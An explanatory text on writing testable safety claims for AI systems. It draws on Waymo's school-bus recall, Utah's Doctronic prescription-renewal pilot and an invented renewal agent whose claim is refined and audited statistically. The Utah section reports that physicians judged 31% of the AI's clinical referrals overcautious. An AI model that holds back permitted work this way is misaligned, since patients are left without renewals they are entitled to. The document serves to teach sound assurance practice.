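Bad news about a claim doesn't always mean that the claim is false. The right response depends on what the news is:

| State of the claim | What has happened | Example | What the supplier should do |
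|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A falsifying condition has occurred | The test finds nine errors where six were allowed | Withdraw the claim, restrict the agent and tell those who relied on it |
| Weakened | Someone has found a defeater that casts doubt on the evidence | The pharmacist who graded the test used last year's drug list | Mark the claim as in doubt, and regrade or retest by a fixed date |
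| Lapsed | The claim's conditions no longer hold | The model's maker has retired the tested snapshot | Stop relying on the claim until a retest, unless a change plan covers the change |

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a patient's report of a wrong renewal. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, as with the old drug list. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. For example, even if the test is sound, its result may not hold at other clinics if all its requests came from one. Only a rebutting defeater can refute the claim, and only if an investigation confirms it and the falsifying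 condition is met.

One defeater can affect several claims. If the pharmacist with the old list also graded the tests for kidney patients and for children, those results are in doubt too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that records the objection, the parts of the safety case it affects and its source. Knowing the source helps a reader tell an observed problem from a hypothetical one.

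*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This rule needs a deadline, because without one a supplier can describe a refuted claim as "under investigation" for months while the agent keeps renewing prescriptions.

### Safety performance indicators

A test happens once, but the supplier has to keep watching for falsifying conditions for as long as the agent is in use. Koopman and Kane designed their safety performance indicator for this purpose. As they define it in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, it has four parts, shown here with an invented example:

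| Part | What it is | Example for a fleet of driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A quantity that bears on safety | Stopped school buses that the cars illegally pass, per 1,000 they meet |
| Evidence | Measurements, as opposed to theoretical calculations | The cars' logs, checked against cameras on the buses |
| Threshold | A value that turns the metric into a yes-or-no answer | At most 1 per 1,000 |
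| Linked claim | The statement in the safety case that depends on the answer | "Our cars illegally pass at most 1 in 1,000 of the stopped school buses they meet" |

A number without a threshold or a linked claim is only a performance figure. If one camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that may be acceptable or dangerous, depending on what the car's other sensors catch.

A breach makes the claim false, because the claim is only that the metric stays within the threshold. If the cars pass 3 buses in 1,000, the statement in the last row is false even if the operator can explain why it happened. A measured rate can cross a threshold by chance, so the operator has to choose a threshold and counting period that make this unlikely. Koopman and Kane take a breach as a sign that the safety case left something out or relied on a false assumption, so the operator has to correct the safety case as well as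 the car.

Indicators can also test the assumptions directly, as Fratrik and Nneji (2020) pointed out in a talk on UL 4600. The renewal agent's safety case assumes that the nurse can keep up with the doubtful requests, so a daily count of these requests could warn the supplier before anybody receives the wrong medicine.

One bad event doesn't necessarily breach a safety claim. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that had driven 437 million kilometres could have had four incidents and still be within budget. But if the first incident came within the first million kilometres, the operator should worry, because at the budgeted rate there is only about a 1% chance of one so early.

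### Waymo's crash record and the school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its record with what average drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are rounded:

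| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and it pools every version of the software. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo treats "safe enough" as a separate claim, which it settles in a safety case before releasing each version. Waymo says it publishes its human benchmarks before comparing itself with them, which makes it harder to pick a flattering benchmark.

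None of these figures would register a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In Texas, drivers must stop for a bus that is showing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading. In 2025 some of Waymo's cars didn't:

- *20 August 2025*: Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new software, some of them stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were in the way and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.
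- *22 September*: the first event that Waymo later traced to this defect took place.
- *17 October*: the agency opened an investigation, prompted by media reports (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).
- *5–17 November*: Waymo installed a fix across the fleet.
- *20 November*: Austin's school district wrote that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still in the road (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025)).
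- *10 December*: Waymo filed a recall of the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.
- *6 November 2026*: NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it.

The claim that Waymo's cars stop for school buses was false, but the violations didn't refute the claim about crashes. Even if five of the violations had each seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to eight, still 86% fewer than the human figure. An average over 271 million miles therefore can't serve as the indicator for a hazard that occurs at a few bus stops each morning. When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that it had to address the bus violations (Bloomberg Government's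 *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)).

Whether the fix failed depends on what Waymo claimed it would do. It may well have corrected the fault described in the recall, since other causes were also at work. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, was a control but mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove on (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

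Some violations also seem to predate the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded violations since May 2025, four months before the first event in Waymo's recall report. The regulator found that most incidents came after the fix, which refutes the broader claim that the cars now reliably stopped. This doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the period after the fix was much longer.

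In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

It is unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers at school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse, while Waymo said they had been better from the start. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, 24 of them to Waymo (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). That is about 0.3%, so Waymo did worse than the average driver if its cars made up less than 0.3% of the traffic meeting those buses. Waymo has mentioned thousands of bus encounters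 a week across the country, but we would need the number of encounters in Austin to settle the question.

The district's police also pointed out that about 98% of the drivers they cited didn't get a second violation. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But all the cars run the same software, so a fault found in one is probably present in the rest.

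Waymo's monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but its safety committee did not begin to analyse the comparative risk until 30 October. On 2 December, 71 days after the event, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses and decided on the recall. If Waymo had set a threshold before the August release, it would have had less to decide.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school-run times. Waymo refused because it thought its fixes were enough (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The later violations support the district's position. However, a suspension would also have carried a risk, because some passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, which crash more often according to Waymo's figures. A supplier should decide before release which of these risks takes priority.

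### The charge that safety cases look only for support

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that safety cases are a good way to catch such problems. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is one of several papers in which she criticises the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises three of her objections. The first is that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest (confirmation bias). The second is that they often write the case after the design is finished, when it is too late to change much. The third is that producing a document can become the goal of the work.

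The loss of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft illustrates all three. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had recently spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case. The case left 40% of the risks open or inadequately dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

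Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. His review recommended renaming them "risk cases", and he agreed with safety researchers at York that people should use them to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. The review also concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. This is a reason to keep the method, but it doesn't count against Leveson's point that the method makes bad safety cases easy to write.

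Safety case researchers concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that people only ever write the case at the end, but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

Hawkins has the people writing a safety case look for objections to their own argument at every step. They can respond to an objection by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding evidence that removes the doubt, placing a requirement on the operators, or monitoring for the problem. Hawkins demonstrates this on an insulin pump whose safety case lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Looking for objections turns up a fourth, allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which earlier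 pumps had caused. The writers keep objections on record even after answering them, so that readers can see what was considered. The example is made up, so it explains the method but doesn't show that it works in practice.

Authors who attack their own work may also choose objections they can answer. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter form of safety case, therefore adds a "countercase", a full argument that the main claim is false. It also requires the case to document a search for defeaters. The engineer Matthew Squair wanted outsiders to attack the case. Replying to Leveson in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list thread among safety engineers, he called for "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and for treating a safety case as a hypothesis that people must challenge before accepting it.

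For the renewal agent, the supplier could pay an outside pharmacist to spend 40 hours looking for wrong renewals, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The pharmacist should record where they looked, because finding nothing is informative if they spent most of that time on scanned letters but means little if they spent only an afternoon on typed allergy entries. The clinic can also ask whether any objection has ever led the supplier to change the agent or narrow the claim. If none has, the supplier probably didn't intend to act on what the search found.

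### What monitoring misses

The bus drivers hadn't reported any of the Austin violations, and the district found them only when it reviewed its own camera footage after the Atlanta case was in the news (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). A clinic that waits for complaints can miss errors in the same way, because a patient who feels ill after a wrong prescription renewal may blame the illness.

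The clinic therefore needs to audit renewals that nobody has complained about, and to audit enough of them to find errors. If it checks 20 randomly chosen requests a month and the agent's error rate is five times its limit of 1 in 1,000, a full year of audits still has a 30% chance of finding no errors. The clinic should also choose auditors who look at the renewals themselves. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance, and an earlier inquiry into British railways had heard the same complaint.

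An audit can also easily miss people outside the scope. If it samples only adults' requests, it won't include a child's prescription ordered through a parent's account. In the pump example, Hawkins treats use that departs from the user's guide as a challenge to the safety case and answers it with training and independent checks on how people use the pump. Waymo's crash comparison similarly leaves out some crashes. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count unless something also hits the Waymo. Waymo uses this rule because police records don't count untouched vehicles either, but the safety case needs another indicator for such crashes.

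### Telling people that a claim has been withdrawn

Car makers normally have to notify owners and dealers of a recall. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles, so it had no one to notify beyond the regulator, according to NHTSA's recall report. But the people most at risk were schoolchildren, who didn't own the cars or ride in them. A supplier that tells only its customers about a failure can likewise fail to warn the people it could hurt.

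If the claim about the renewal agent fails, the supplier should tell:

- the clinics, on the same day, so that they can stop the agent from sending orders by itself
- patients who may have received a wrong renewal, through their clinic, starting with the most dangerous medicines
- the pharmacies that fill the agent's orders
- the regulator, if the agent counts as a medical device
- any company that relied on the claim in its own safety case

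The notice should quote the claim, identify the affected configuration and dates, describe what went wrong and tell each recipient what to do. If the claim has only lapsed, the notice should say so, because patients may otherwise stop taking medicines that are safe for them. The supplier should also leave the old claim on its website, marked as withdrawn and dated. If it deletes the page, a clinic that bought the agent because of that claim may never find out that it no longer holds.

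## A complete claim for a prescription-renewal agent

Doctronic, a health technology company, has run a real renewal agent in Utah since January 2026. The chatbot renews residents' repeat prescriptions, at $4 each when it launched, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, Doctronic needed state regulators to agree not to enforce certain rules against it for 12 months. The state has published the agreement, its reviews of the pilot and its correspondence with doctors who wanted the pilot stopped.

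### Utah's published conditions

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties had signed by 24 October 2025, describes how a renewal works:

1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the label of the old prescription.
2. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that records the medicines pharmacies have dispensed.
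3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug still works.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

Under the original terms, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went out, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it went out. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second step. Under the old rule, 250 patients on blood pressure tablets could have ended the advance checks for blood thinners too.

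The table compares the published conditions with the ten-slot template from the eye-screening example:

| Slot | What Utah's documents contain | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days of 192 listed medicines (the state later removed two); no new prescriptions, dose changes or controlled drugs | Yes |
| Population | Utah residents with a verified identity and prescription; no exclusions for age, pregnancy or kidney disease | Partly |
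| Configuration | No model version; the company may keep updating the system | No |
| Hazard | A duty to report complaints and adverse outcomes, but no definition of a wrong renewal | Partly |
| Limit | Rates to track, such as agreement with physicians, but no number for any of them | No |
| Controls | Identity checks, referral to physicians, pharmacists' right to query a renewal, three phases of review | Yes, but without failure rates |
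| Evidence | A study of 500 urgent-care cases before launch, and physicians' reviews since | Partly |
| Limitations | A later state memo on what the dispensing record leaves out | Partly |
| Period of validity | October 2025 to October 2026; any extension needs a new decision | Yes |
| Falsifying conditions | The state may end the pilot at any time, but no result obliges it to | No |

Nobody can prove the claim wrong, because it doesn't specify a configuration, a limit or falsifying conditions. The missing configuration is also relevant to a criticism by Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she warned that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it got at first.

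In Utah's defence, the agreement is permission to run an experiment, and it says that the state doesn't endorse the product. But both sides have made safety claims about the agent. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Politico that it was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot as "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviews every refill. That argument is reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones, in which a physician no longer reviews every refill.

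### What agreement with doctors measures

Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care consultations, which require a diagnosis. A renewal starts from a known diagnosis and requires checking whether the existing treatment is still safe, so the 99.2% figure applies to a different intended use. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so in at least 18% of them the two agreed on the treatment but not on the most likely illness.

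The pilot's first five months produced more relevant figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of the clinical referrals overcautious.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had held back. Agreement rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither news report mentions a second review of the renewals that the first physician had approved. If the second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, that review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

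In a slide presentation called *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's judgement is about as good as a typical physician's when both have the same information. But the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If that information omits a patient's latest kidney test, the AI and the physician may both approve a dangerous renewal, which would raise the agreement rate.

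The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The news reports give percentages without the number of cases, which a reader would need to calculate an upper bound. Even if physicians had found no wrong renewals among the first 1,250 patients, with one request each, the bound would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 400.

After about three months, the state said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is only mildly reassuring, since patients can't report errors they haven't noticed.

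### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that somebody must reassess the patient at every refill, and that otherwise a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported them, and the American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards. The state refused the board's request the next day. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor, though the state says that medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch.

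Two weeks later the state conceded part of the clinical argument. A dispensing record shows what a patient collected from the pharmacy, but not a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy or a hospital letter stopping the drug. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. It recommends that the company encourage, but not require, patients to connect their health records or have a free video appointment.

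The memo gives two main reasons for not requiring it. One is access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no records to connect. The other is that the list of medicines already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This second reason is weaker, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memo itself says kidney results are relevant to it. The memo also proposes a recent blood test for patients on the water tablet chlorthalidone, and regular physician visits for those on any of three drugs that prevent blood clots.

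Utah's newer agreements set numerical thresholds. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fail the first test, though the two companies may count disagreements differently.

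Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne creams, must reach 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients it must send to a physician (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)). A severe adverse event would put physicians back in charge of every prescription. This rule is close to a proper falsifying condition because it specifies both an observation and a consequence.

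The number of cases is still small. Physicians check the first 100 patients in advance, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports. If 20 of those patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such patients.

### An invented claim in three drafts

Everything from here on is invented. The supplier of the renewal agent has sold it to a group of 12 clinics that handle about 10,000 requests a month between them. A pharmacist now reviews the doubtful requests. The brochure still promises that "the renewal agent is safe", and the clinics have asked for something they can check. The supplier's first attempt is:

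> The renewal agent safely renews repeat prescriptions for adults at the 12 clinics.

This fixes the task and the population. The clinics now know that nobody is vouching for children's prescriptions or for new treatments. But "safely" can still mean anything, so the supplier tries again:

> When adults at the 12 clinics ask to renew one of 120 listed medicines, the agent releases fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests despite a listed contraindication.

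The second draft specifies the hazard, the unit and the limit. Each of the 120 medicines comes with a list of its contraindications, so two reviewers can count the same cases. "Releases" means an order reaches the pharmacy, whether the agent sent it alone or the pharmacist approved it.

The supplier could still meet this limit in a test by having the pharmacist check every request, then stop the checks once the clinics had signed. It could also replace the model. The third draft rules out both:

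> When adults at the 12 clinics ask to renew one of 120 listed medicines, configuration 2.1, with a pharmacist reviewing every request it flags, releases fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests despite a listed contraindication. This claim is valid for six months from the day the agent goes live.

The supplier freezes configuration 2.1 for those six months and attaches a record of its model snapshot, instructions, tools and data sources. A drug regulator may publish a new warning during that time, so the supplier lets the clinics take a medicine off the list and send requests for it to the pharmacist. Any other change makes the claim lapse.

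### Testing the claim

The supplier draws 3,600 past requests at random, 300 from each clinic and never two from the same patient. It runs them through the whole configuration, including the pharmacist's review. Two outside pharmacists then compare every released request with the patient's full record, scanned letters included. Before they start, the supplier writes down what each result will mean:

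| Wrong releases | Observed rate | Upper bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.083% | The test supports the claim |
| 1 | 0.028% | 0.13% | Neither supported nor refuted |
| 2 | 0.056% | 0.175% | Neither supported nor refuted |
| 8 | 0.22% | 0.40% | The test refutes the claim |

A test with two failures doesn't support the claim, though the supplier will be tempted to call it a pass because the observed rate of 0.056% is well below the limit of 0.1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.15% would make two errors or fewer in about one such test in ten, so the test hasn't ruled out rates above the limit.

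Two errors don't refute the claim either, because an agent exactly at the limit would make 3.6 errors on average in 3,600 requests. Refuting the claim requires a count that would be very unlikely if the agent met its limit. An agent at the limit makes seven or more errors about 7% of the time and eight or more about 3% of the time, so eight is the smallest count that refutes the claim by the usual 5% convention.

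With one to seven failures, the supplier can't issue the claim. It can run a larger test on new requests, fixing the size in advance, or it can make a weaker claim. Two failures, for example, support "fewer than 2 in 1,000", and the clinics would then have to decide whether they can accept up to 20 wrong renewals a month.

The agent can pass this test only if it has no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.04% would have none 24% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 0.01% would have none about 70% of the time. In this example, the pharmacists find no failures, so the claim stands.

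### Patients with reduced kidney function

One of the clinics' doctors asks how many of the 3,600 patients had reduced kidney function, which makes many common drugs build up in the body. There were 180, and all their requests were clean, but 180 requests are too few to support a limit below about 1.7% for these patients, which is 17 times the limit in the claim.

The overall result can't make up for this. These patients are one in 20, so if the agent got 1.5% of their requests wrong and made no other mistakes, its overall error rate would be only 0.075% and the claim would still be true.

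The supplier has to test more of them or exclude them. To support the same limit for this group, it needs 2,995 clean requests from different patients. The 12 clinics may not have that many, so the supplier excludes the group for now. That leaves 3,420 clean requests and raises the upper bound to 0.088%, still within the 0.1% limit. But if the outside pharmacists overlooked more than about one in eight wrong releases, the true bound would be above the limit.

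Excluding the group after the test is honest here because the exclusion doesn't remove any failures. If the test had found two wrong releases, both in kidney patients, the same exclusion would have turned an unsupported claim into a supported one, and the supplier would have needed a new test.

The agent also has to recognise the patients it must not handle. It checks the latest kidney result in the record and passes the request to the pharmacist if the result is low or more than a year old. If patients with low results make 5% of the requests, the pharmacist gets about 500 more a month, plus those from patients without a recent result. Doctronic couldn't apply this rule from a dispensing record alone.

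### The monthly audit

Once the agent is live, an outside pharmacist checks 1,000 randomly chosen requests each month against the full records. If four or more are wrong releases, the supplier withdraws the claim, and the agent stops sending orders by itself that day. This count is the claim's safety performance indicator. The supplier compared three thresholds:

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at exactly the limit (0.1%) | Chance of detection if the true rate is 0.2% | Chance of detection if the true rate is 0.5% |
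|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 8.0% | 32.3% | 87.6% |
| 4 failures | 1.9% | 14.3% | 73.6% |
| 5 failures | 0.4% | 5.2% | 56.0% |

After a false alarm, the clinics' staff have to handle 10,000 requests a month themselves until the supplier has retested the agent. If the true rate is 0.5% and the alarm doesn't go off, about 50 renewals that month will be wrong instead of the ten that the limit allows. The percentages above are for a single month. Over six months, an agent exactly at the limit would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm with the alarm set at three, and about an 11% chance with it set at four.

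An alarm threshold of four is a sensible compromise if the main worry is a sudden large failure, such as a broken search tool. At a true rate of 0.5%, two audits in a row would miss the problem about 7% of the time. A good agent, with a true rate of 0.04%, has only about a 0.5% chance of setting off the alarm in six months.

The audit is much less likely to catch a small deterioration. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, twice its limit, has about a 40% chance of passing all six audits. Checking 3,000 requests a month, with an alarm at eight, would raise the monthly chance of detection to about 26% at that rate and 98% at 0.5%, with slightly fewer false alarms. At two minutes a request, the checking would take 100 hours a month instead of 33. If a wrong renewal of one of the 120 medicines could easily kill somebody, the clinics should pay for the larger audit or take that medicine off the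 list.

### The finished claim

> When adults at the 12 clinics ask to renew one of 120 listed medicines at the same dose, configuration 2.1 of the agent, with a pharmacist reviewing every request it flags, releases fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests despite a listed contraindication. This claim is valid for six months from the day the agent goes live. It excludes children, pregnant patients, controlled drugs, and patients with reduced kidney function or no kidney result from the past year, and the agent passes their requests to the pharmacist. We tested the agent on 3,420 past requests, one per patient, and two outside pharmacists graded every released request. They found no wrong releases, which gives an upper bound of 0.088% at 95% confidence. The claimed limit allows up to ten wrong releases a month across the clinics and doesn't separate severe errors from minor ones. The test supports a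 limit of only about 1% for any single clinic and about 10% for a typical medicine on the list. We did not test for contraindications missing from the patient's record, refusals of medicines that patients need, or deliberate attacks. We will withdraw this claim if a monthly audit of 1,000 random requests finds four or more wrong releases, or if the agent sends a single order for a medicine that isn't on the list. We will suspend it until a retest if anyone changes the configuration other than by removing a medicine from the list, if the pharmacist can no longer review every flagged request before release, or if a recheck of the test finds a wrong release that the graders missed. In any of these cases the agent will only draft renewals, and we will tell the clinics the same day.

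The last ground for suspension is strict because one wrong release among 3,420 requests would raise the upper bound to 0.14%, and the test would no longer support the claim.

### Questions for a reviewer

A clinic, auditor or regulator who receives a claim like this can start with these questions:

- Would two reviewers who had never met count the same failures from this definition?
- How many failures does the limit allow here in a year, and have the doctors agreed to that number?
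- Is the configuration running today the one that the supplier tested?
- How many independent cases did the supplier test, who graded them, and could the graders see anything that the agent couldn't?
- Which group of patients has the fewest test cases, and what is the upper bound for that group alone?
- What happens when somebody the claim excludes makes a request anyway?
- What result would have stopped the supplier from issuing the claim, and when did it write that down?
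- If the error rate rose to five times the limit tomorrow, how long would the audit probably take to notice, and how many patients would receive a wrong renewal in the meantime?
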